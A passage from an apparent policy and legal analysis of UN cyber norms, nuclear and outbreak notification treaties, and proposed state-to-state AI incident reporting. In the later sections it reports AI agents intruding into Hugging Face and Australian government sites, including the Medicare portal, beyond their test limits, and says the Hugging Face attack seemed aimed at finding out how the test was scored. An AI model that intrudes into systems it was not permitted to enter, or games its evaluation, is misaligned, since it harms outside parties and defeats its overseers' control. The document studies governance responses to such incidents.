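The Assembly then set up a fifth group, with twenty-five members, to work out how states should put the norms into practice and how international law applies in cyberspace. It ended its last session on 23 June 2017 without a report. That October its chair, the German diplomat Karsten Geier, explained why to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, as recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 19th meeting* (2017). The members had largely agreed on practical matters, such as procedures for notifying another state of an attack and templates for judging how serious it was, but they remained deeply divided over international law.

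The dispute concerned three bodies of law. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to use force in self-defence after an armed attack. The law of countermeasures covers lawful retaliation for a breach of international law. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how states fight. For example, it forbids deliberate attacks on civilians.

In 2015 the experts had only hinted at self-defence and humanitarian law. They noted "the inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law", which states could read as including self-defence if they wished. They also listed four principles of humanitarian law without naming that body of law. *Back to Square One?*, published by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), suggests that this indirect wording was partly why the 2015 talks succeeded. According to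 The Cipher Brief's *Geopolitics Eclipses International Law*, some states had blocked any mention of self-defence or Article 51.

In 2017 the American expert, Markoff, wanted the group to state plainly that all three apply. In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (2017), she argued that conflict is less likely when states know how others may lawfully respond to an attack, and that the law restrains the response as well as permitting it. She concluded that those who refused to affirm this believed they could act in cyberspace without limits.

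Cuba's representative thought the draft would let powerful states punish weak ones. In *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session* (2017), he objected that it treated malicious computer use as equivalent to an armed attack, so a state that merely claimed to be a victim could impose sanctions or even take military action. He added that applying humanitarian law would legitimise war in cyberspace. Cuba wanted a binding treaty and a working group open to all states. Russia and China reportedly rejected the text as well, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017). The article calls the refusal irresponsible because no international lawyer could deny that these laws apply.

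Markoff had the better legal argument. In 2013 an earlier group that included Russia and China had already accepted that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, and Article 51 is part of the Charter. But Rodríguez's worry was at least partly genuine. The law does not settle how much damage a cyberattack must do to count as an armed attack, and a victim may be wrong about who carried it out.

Geier kept looking for a compromise for weeks. The overwhelming majority of the experts, but not all, accepted his terms for another meeting. The eleven norms survived because nobody had challenged them, and Geier told the committee that the earlier reports were unaffected. Kastelic notes that the 2015 group had moved international law to a separate agenda item, which probably also helped.

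However, the separation was incomplete. The fifth group had to agree on a single report or issue none, so a dispute about the law of war also blocked its advice on notifications and emergency contacts. States did not get similar guidance until 2021. Negotiators can lose minimal norms by putting them in the same document as a contested question.

### The directory and the permanent mechanism

In 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups. The United States sponsored a sixth expert group with limited membership, and Russia sponsored one open to every state. Both groups adopted reports by consensus in 2021, according to *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Later that year the two countries jointly introduced a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

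The sixth expert group, which included Russia and China but not Cuba, also managed to mention international humanitarian law by name. The experts wrote that it applies only in armed conflict, and that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". This addressed Rodríguez's fear. On self-defence, they only repeated the indirect reference from 2015.

A second open group met from 2021 to 2025. Kastelic finds no record of any state explicitly opposing the norms there, though some questioned their legitimacy or effectiveness. Most of the states that spoke wanted to focus on implementing the existing norms, while Russia, Iran, Cuba and a few others pressed for new norms or a binding treaty. The group failed to adopt even a voluntary checklist of practical steps and left it for further discussion, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent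 cybersecurity mechanism*.

The most concrete product of these talks is a global directory of officials whom other governments can contact in a serious cyber incident. The experts proposed it in 2015, and states launched it on 9 May 2024. According to the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), the UN secretariat sends the contacts a test message twice a year, and the group's chair held four days of simulation exercises in March 2025. Some states had still not named a contact by July 2025. The report describes tests and exercises, but no real incident in which a government had used the directory. With the AI incident channels that some governments now want, it would likewise take far less effort to compile a list of contacts than to get officials to use it in a crisis.

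States also agreed in July 2025 to replace the temporary groups with a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, which is to meet twice a year and decide by consensus. It began in March 2026 by electing Egriselda López of El Salvador as its first chair. Russia did not oppose her but complained about the procedure, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). The organisational session ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would help run the working groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026).

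The UN Global Mechanism held its first full session from 20 to 24 July 2026. Russia again called for legally binding agreements and for improvements to the directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The working groups are due to meet in December. In April, the advocacy organisation Global Partners Digital (2026) had warned that the mechanism would slow down and lose ambition if states took consensus to mean unanimity. That seems likely, since consensus already let a few states block the report in 2017.

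### Attacks since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly adopted its resolution on the norms. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv a year later.

In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked computers in British hospitals, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea. WannaCry spread through a software flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly known about for years and kept secret until someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting it.

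On 27 June 2017, four days after the experts gave up in New York, another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It paralysed the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and American officials put the total damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied it. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018, and the European Union did so in July 2020. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers over NotPetya and the Ukrainian blackouts, but none of them has stood trial.

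These penalties did not end the attacks. In February 2022, shortly before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network. This cut off users in Ukraine and the remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed this attack to Russia too.

In September 2022, Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack that had shut down the Albanian government's online services. It was the first state to cut ties with another because of a cyberattack. The White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm on critical infrastructure. Within days of the break, hackers attacked the computers of Albania's border police.

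The United States and China have accused each other of hacking national infrastructure. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied this. In October 2025, China's security ministry accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.

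Governments have described the trend themselves, without saying who is responsible. In 2021, the UN Group of Governmental Experts wrote that harmful activity against critical infrastructure had become "increasingly serious", and in 2025 the Open-Ended Working Group expressed serious concern about a further increase.

None of this measures compliance. States can report on their own efforts in a voluntary survey, and Russia has submitted a review of how well its legislation conforms to the norms. Such reports cover laws and institutions, so a government could do well in them while its intelligence services attacked power stations abroad. Counting known attacks is not enough either, because researchers would also need to know which attacks governments had considered and dropped, and why. The major powers have not blacked out each other's cities, but fear of retaliation could explain that even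 if the norms had no effect.

Still, the evidence is strong enough to show that states agreed to the infrastructure norm much more readily than they have kept it. Agreeing was easy because the norm was voluntary and added little to existing law. *The UN GGE is dead*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes binding rules and punishment for violations as the remedy after 2017. Binding rules alone would change little here, since norm (f) already applies only to conduct that breaks binding law. Punishment would matter more, but sanctions on a few officers harmed Russia much less than NotPetya harmed its victims.

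The norms have served to some extent as a standard for accusations, as in the Albanian case. The foundation ICT4Peace, which thinks great-power rivalry has outpaced norm-making, sees the permanent mechanism as a place to call out violations. But the norms are not becoming customary law, because governments keep calling them voluntary. Still, governments accused of attacks usually deny them, much as those accused of torture do, and none openly claims a right to cut power to foreign cities in peacetime.

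### Two norms and the four questions

The norm on emergency response teams has probably held. Governments rarely accuse each other of attacking these teams or of using them for attacks, though they often accuse each other of other misconduct. This is weak evidence, because spies could be inside a team's systems without anyone knowing. Politics has also hurt cooperation between the teams. In 2022 their international association, FIRST, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

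All states gain from the norm against harming another state's computer emergency response teams, because malicious software crosses borders and a competent team abroad helps stop it before it reaches them. States can accept the norm without settling any dispute about rights or war. A team would probably notice serious damage to its own systems, but might not know who caused it. If a rival cheats, a state that keeps the norm may lose its team's services for a while, but attacking the rival's team first would not have made it safer. Governments therefore have little reason to cheat, and might well leave the teams alone even without the norm.

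The infrastructure norm does worse on every question except perhaps the first. Most people everywhere would be safer if all states followed it, but a government at war may gain more from attacking the enemy's power grid than it loses by exposing its own. The norm also depends on disputed law. States that disagree about when humanitarian law applies to a cyberattack will disagree about whether a particular blackout broke the norm.

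When a cyberattack causes a blackout, it is not immediately clear who was responsible. The United States took nearly five years to charge anyone over the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Such delays make cheating more attractive, as in the repeated game described in the previous section.

Cheating is also much more dangerous here. If one state stays out of its rival's power grid but the rival hides malicious code in the first state's grid, the first state will enter any war between them at a serious disadvantage. It cannot easily rule this out, because well-hidden code may go unnoticed for years. So each state has a reason to prepare attacks on the other's grid, even if both would prefer that neither did.

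## Telling other states about a serious AI accident

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden about 1,100 kilometres away. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got denials. That evening a Soviet newsreader read a statement of a few sentences admitting an accident.

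The silence did harm, because iodine tablets protect the thyroid best if people take them before exposure or within a few hours of it. Poland's own monitoring stations picked up the cloud, and the government began handing out iodine on the evening of 29 April, more than three days after the explosion.

After the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986, both sides of the Cold War soon wanted a rule on reporting nuclear accidents. The leaders of the G7 called for a reporting convention on 5 May, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a warning system in a television address on 14 May. Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in four weeks that summer. States adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The drafters could work fast because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on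 the subject in 1985, and because the drafters left out compensation for damage and binding safety standards for reactors.

### The 1986 convention

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) makes the duty to notify depend on three conditions. The accident must involve a listed type of facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste site or a shipment of nuclear fuel. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that could affect safety in another state, so states do not have to report a leak that will clearly stay inside the plant.

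The convention covers both company and government facilities under a state's jurisdiction or control. A government therefore cannot excuse its silence by saying that a private firm ran the plant.

The convention requires a state to give notice "forthwith" of the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly supply details including the cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, and the protective measures taken or planned. It only has to send the data it has at that point, and the cause may be "assumed or established", so an incomplete investigation is no reason to wait. It must then send updates at appropriate intervals. The convention sets no deadline in hours.

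The notice goes to the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, to every state that the accident may physically affect. The IAEA then informs its other members. Each state must name a contact point that is always available. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provided it in confidence.

The list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. Article 3 provides only that states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would voluntarily report accidents with weapons. Such accidents had already happened, as in 1968, when an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice.

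The United States and the Soviet Union had nevertheless accepted a binding duty in one narrower case. In a 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They kept their weapons out of a general safety treaty but agreed to warn each other when staying silent could be fatal to both. Military AI systems may well need the same arrangement, exempt from a general treaty but covered by a duty to warn of accidents that could start a war.

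The convention does not guarantee that states will report accidents openly. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that does not occur naturally. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at Mayak. Russia denied any accident, and no state has ever accepted responsibility. It isn't clear that anyone broke the convention, because it covers only releases that could endanger other countries, and the amounts that reached them were harmless. This threshold makes it easier for a government to decide that it has nothing to report.

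### Twenty-four hours for an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind almost every state and are stricter about how quickly states must report. An earlier version required governments to report only a few named diseases, such as cholera and plague, so China had no duty to report SARS, a new respiratory disease, when it appeared in Guangdong in November 2002. The World Health Organization (WHO) heard about the outbreak from Chinese authorities in February 2003.

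Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005. They kept a short list of diseases that a state must always report, including smallpox and SARS, and added a test for everything else. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. They ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it might spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, so the whole process can take three days.

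Experience with the health regulations also shows why governments hide outbreaks. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the world was punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants. The regulations require states to justify such restrictions to the WHO, but governments often don't.

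Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting an outbreak does a government 2 units of harm through lost trade and embarrassment, and that getting caught hiding one does it 5. A government that considers nothing else will report only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 2/5, or 40 per cent. If other states agreed to milder restrictions and so halved the harm from reporting, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent.

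The regulations also try to make outbreaks harder to hide by letting the WHO act on unofficial reports. On 31 December 2019, its China office noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked China about it on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

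The United States and China have agreed in principle to warn each other about AI accidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and said afterwards that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

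The two leaders endorsed the idea in Washington later that week. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

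The two texts hardly differ except in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", the Indian newspaper Mint reported, but kept using its own term. Each government could therefore announce the channel without giving way on the name.

The summit texts also give equally little detail. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no start date, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Bessent's proposal had been about threats to national security, but the summit texts mention only "incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump told reporters America was at least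 a year ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up".

The mechanism was still not operational in mid-November. The American state broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the governments had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments were due to settle the details when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

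If they did, neither side announced it. Bessent's main news the next day was that the leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. China's state news agency quoted Xi on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government appears to have said since that the channel is working.

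Even a working line needs someone to answer it. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that an AI channel does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to accept that they share vulnerabilities. That is true of agreeing to the channel, but using it in a crisis requires at least enough trust to believe that the caller may be telling the truth.

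### What an AI notice would have to define

States would need to agree on which incidents to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. AI agents often exceed their instructions, usually in trivial ways, so a duty to report every case would make the few that matter hard to find. The health regulations offer a better design, a short list of events to report plus a test for events not on the list. The list could include an AI system entering or disrupting computers abroad without permission, and copies of a powerful model running outside their developer's control. For anything else, officials could ask whether the event is serious and whether it might affect another country. Reporting a near miss that never left the laboratory could be voluntary, as it is for accidents with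 nuclear weapons.

How quickly a state should report an AI accident depends on what the notice is for. If it is meant to help other states protect their systems, a day or so will often be soon enough. Preventing a government from mistaking the accident for an attack can require a faster warning. US and Chinese experts say in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had ordered it. That would require an immediate call, followed by a written notice.

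The rule must also specify when the notice period starts. A sensible rule would need two periods, one for the company to tell its government and another for the government to tell other states. If a single period started with the accident, governments would miss the deadline through no fault of their own when companies told them late. If it started when the government found out, a company could postpone the notice by keeping quiet.

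*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. Washington and Moscow agreed to set these up in 1987 and still use them to exchange short, formatted messages at any hour. A state could report an AI accident on a similar form, stating what happened and when, which kinds of system it affected, whether it is still going on, how the recipient can block it, what the sender thinks caused it, and whether any government ordered it. The form should allow "unknown" as an answer.

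Under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, the state with jurisdiction or control over the plant must notify other states. For AI, that could be the state where the developer is based or the state where another party runs the model. In October 2026 researchers reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. According to Khaleej Times, Tencent replied that the activity came from its evaluations of other companies' models, which would make Tencent the operator but not the developer. The duty should fall on the operator's state, because the operator can switch the agents off and has the records of what they did.

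A direct line between Washington and Beijing leaves out other countries, including Australia, which OpenAI was slow to tell about an AI agent's intrusion into a government portal. No international body passes on notices of AI accidents the way the IAEA does for nuclear accidents. The UN's directory of cyber contacts might be a workable start if governments use it.

*Limits on use.* Recipients need to act on a notice, so they must be free to pass the relevant parts to companies that run power grids or hospitals. They should promise not to publish confidential details or use them to break into the systems that the notice describes as damaged. The promise not to break in is close to unenforceable because intelligence agencies work in secret, so a sender should assume that those agencies will read everything in the notice.

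### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers from many countries, including China, publish AI models and data. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* it released that August. The Straits Times puts the number of agents at 700.

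Although both companies were American, people all over the world download files from Hugging Face, and an intruder on such a platform could in principle tamper with them. Until someone had ruled this out, the breach could have mattered for the security of other states, which is roughly the test in the 1986 convention. This makes the case for notifying other states good but not overwhelming.

Suppose a rule had been in force that, like the health regulations, allowed 48 hours to assess a report and 24 hours to notify. Suppose also that developers had 24 hours to tell their government after finding that their own system had caused an incident, and that the government then had 24 hours to pass this on. The United States would have had to send the notices, because it had jurisdiction over both companies.

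| Date | Event | Notice from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. | None, assuming that the government did not yet know. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach. | By 19 July: a serious intrusion at a platform with users abroad; source unknown; advice on what those users should check. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible. | By 22 July: an American company's agents went beyond the limits of a test; no government ordered it; whether the activity has stopped; whom to contact. |
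| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports. | A final update on the cause and the changes OpenAI has made. |

Other governments would have learned little from the first notice that they could not read in the news. The second would have mattered more, because any government that suspected a foreign intelligence service would have known to stop looking for one. It would have arrived nine days after the attack ended, but diplomacy would account for only one of those days. OpenAI took a week to connect the attack to its own agents, so in this case better monitoring inside the company would have sped up the warning far more than a better hotline.

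The July notices could not have explained why the agents attacked. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. A rule requiring governments to wait for such an explanation would have delayed the warning by more than a month.

No such rule bound anyone in July. Al-Sayed points out that the 1987 centres handle information about the states' own weapons, whereas information about AI accidents is held by companies. American regulation is light, and some of the recent incidents became known only because the companies reported them. A California law does require large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Counting from OpenAI's discovery, the fifteen-day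 deadline would have been 4 August. But a breach that injured nobody might not meet the law's definition, and a report to California does not inform the Chinese government.

The 1986 convention shows that private ownership of AI is no obstacle in principle to a notification agreement. But governments license and inspect nuclear plants, so they usually learn of accidents there. If a state promised to give notice of AI accidents but didn't require its companies to report them, it could pass on only what they chose to disclose.

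### Secrets, blame and false notices

A government may fear that reporting an accident will show a rival what its AI systems can do, and to some extent it will. Reporting that an agent has broken into a well-defended network reveals that the agent is capable of this. If the model is unreleased or belongs to the military, the report may also reveal that it exists. A government that complains about an intrusion, in turn, reveals that it can detect one.

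The notice, however, need not include most of what a rival would want to know. Under the 1986 convention, states must report data that help other states limit the harm, such as the quantity and height of the release, but not the reactor's design. An AI notice could likewise leave out how the developer trained the model and exactly how the agents got in. If the agents used an unknown flaw in common software, the developer should tell the software's manufacturer first, so that users can repair their copies before other governments learn the details. Developers themselves also publish a good deal about their models' hacking abilities. The objection is much stronger for military systems. An AI rule could make notice about them voluntary but, like the 1971 agreement, require it for accidents that might start a war.

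The fear of blame is harder to address. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, that Chinese laboratories are afraid of revealing things that might damage their reputation. OpenAI and the American government also have reputations to lose. States could agree that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility, as the UN's cyber experts said in 2021 about acknowledging a report of an attack. That would help more with legal liability than with bad publicity. States should not promise that a notice protects the sender from all consequences, since the victims may deserve compensation.

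States can make reporting less damaging by keeping notices confidential for a time, or make getting caught worse by treating a hidden accident much more severely than a reported one. The chance that a hidden accident will be discovered depends on its type. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and a developer whose agents attack outsiders should expect the victim to notice first. An accident that leaves no victim outside the company is much easier to hide, which is another reason to base the duty to report on effects abroad.

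A notice could also be a lie. A government that had ordered an attack could use the accident channel to blame a rogue AI agent. The recipient should therefore judge a notice by the evidence and help that come with it. A government that really has lost control of some agents can identify the computers they are using, help to shut them down and hand over records that the victim can compare with its own. An attacker could fake some of this, but would have to give up its access to the victim's network to make the story convincing. Even with this evidence and help, a truthful sender might not persuade the recipient, particularly in the first hour, when being believed matters most.

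### Notification and the four questions

Every state with computers to protect would benefit from being warned about AI accidents elsewhere. The exchange would be unequal at first, because most known incidents have come from American laboratories and the United States would presumably send more notices than it received. But it would also gain from sending them, and few rules between rivals reward compliance in this way. If American AI agents were loose in a Chinese power company's network, the American government would badly want China to know that it had not ordered an attack, even if China never sent a warning in return.

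Notification also raises few disputes over values, as long as the threshold for it is technical. Governments can agree that an AI agent entered a foreign network without permission even if they disagree about who should lead in AI. Disputes would be more likely if they also counted harmful content as an incident. China might then want notices about AI systems that spread political material it has banned, and the United States would see this as a request to help with censorship.

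Breaches of a notification norm would be only partly visible to other states. The victim of an intrusion will often notice it, but may never learn whose agents were responsible or when their developer found out. This makes it hard to tell whether a state delayed its notice or learned of the accident late. After the ruthenium release of 2017, scientists had measurements from all over Europe, but no government admitted to an accident. AI agents may leave fainter traces, and their operators can rent computers in a third country.

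A state loses little if it reports its accidents while its rival hides them. It suffers some embarrassment and gives away some information, but it keeps its weapons, models and defences. It would lose more if it came to rely on the channel and took its rival's silence to mean that nothing had happened. Governments that join such an arrangement should keep watching their own networks as closely as they would without it.

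## The OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal: a state's duty to prevent harm abroad

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website, and the Australian government did not find out until September. OpenAI has since apologised, and Australia is preparing a law. Neither Australia nor the United States, where OpenAI is based, appears to have said publicly whether the United States failed in its own duty to prevent harm abroad. Under present law it probably did not, though a few changes to the facts would make that much less clear.

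### From the June breach to the October hearing

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Researchers look up aggregate figures on its statistics portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. The fullest account of the portal breach comes from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released through parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (18 June in California).

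OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had made the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. "The impact is relatively minor, but the incident is very serious," said the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026).

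Marles also said that the agent had used three other government websites only as a member of the public might. That description seems too lenient, since one belonged to the health institute whose non-public data the agent had tried to get. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

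OpenAI discovered the breach while searching its old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. That was 29 days later, and 83 days after the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributes the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

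Australia caused some of the delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not notice the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the message nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman and announced the breach from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly.

OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself. By then, OpenAI had told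 more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The week before the hearing, it had also reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised a regulator with power to impose penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, which carries a Reuters report, says that companies will have to report breaches and the government plans to introduce the legislation next year. The review said only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The federal police told parliament they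 had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### When a company's act counts as a state's

A state is responsible in international law only for conduct that the law attributes to it. The International Law Commission set out the rules for attribution in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and of other bodies that exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for the conduct of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct that it later adopts as its own, as Iran did with the seizure of the American embassy.

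The test for control is strict. In *Nicaragua* (1986) the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but would not attribute the rebels' abuses to it without proof that it had directed or enforced the particular operations in which they occurred. No published evidence suggests that an American official ordered or directed OpenAI's test. The US government buys AI services from the company, but that does not make it responsible for everything the company does. The Medicare breach was therefore not an act of the United States.

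The result would probably have been different if an American military or intelligence laboratory had been running the agent. A state is responsible for the conduct of its officials even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. No international court has applied this rule to an AI agent, but a government could hardly avoid responsibility by arguing that its agent had acted against instructions, since the same argument fails for soldiers.

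Even then, Australia would have had to show that the breach violated one of its rights. International law has no general ban on espionage, and states disagree about whether one state violates another's sovereignty merely by entering its computers. The African Union's members say it does, while Britain says international law has no specific rule against it. The agent read some program files and left a small test file behind, which makes the breach a poor case for settling the disagreement.

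### From Trail Smelter to the climate opinion

Australia would not need to attribute the agent's conduct to the United States if the American government had a duty to prevent that conduct. The wrong would then be the government's own failure to control a private company. International courts have developed such a duty in cases about smoke, mines, rivers and the climate.

From the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In *Trail Smelter* (1941), an arbitral tribunal held that a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also limited the smelter's operations. The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had agreed beforehand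 to pay for proven damage and the tribunal borrowed much of its reasoning from US Supreme Court cases between American states.

*Corfu Channel* (1949) dealt with whether a state knew of a danger in its territory. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania had watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them, and had not warned the ships. The judges said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. They added that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew, though a victim state that cannot investigate there may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

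In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a paper-pulp plant that a Finnish company had built on the Uruguayan bank of the river between the two countries. The court confirmed that customary law requires a state to use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. This is a duty of due diligence, so the state must take reasonable steps but need not guarantee the outcome. It must adopt suitable rules and enforce them against both public and private operators. If a project may do significant harm across a border, the state must also have the risk assessed beforehand. The court found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before authorising the works, but it rejected the pollution claim because Argentina had not proved that the plant caused the alleged damage.

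The court went furthest in its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. It held that states must meet a stringent standard of due diligence in protecting the climate system, and that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate emissions by private companies. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts give them considerable weight.

Three of these four decisions concern the environment, so they do not obviously extend to AI. The International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". Harm from an AI agent shutting down a foreign power station would surely qualify, but harm from one copying some files might not. *Corfu Channel* is a better foundation because the court based the duty on other states' rights and did not limit it to pollution or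 mines. However, that duty is also narrower, since it covers only what a state knowingly allows.

### The threshold of harm, and what Washington knew

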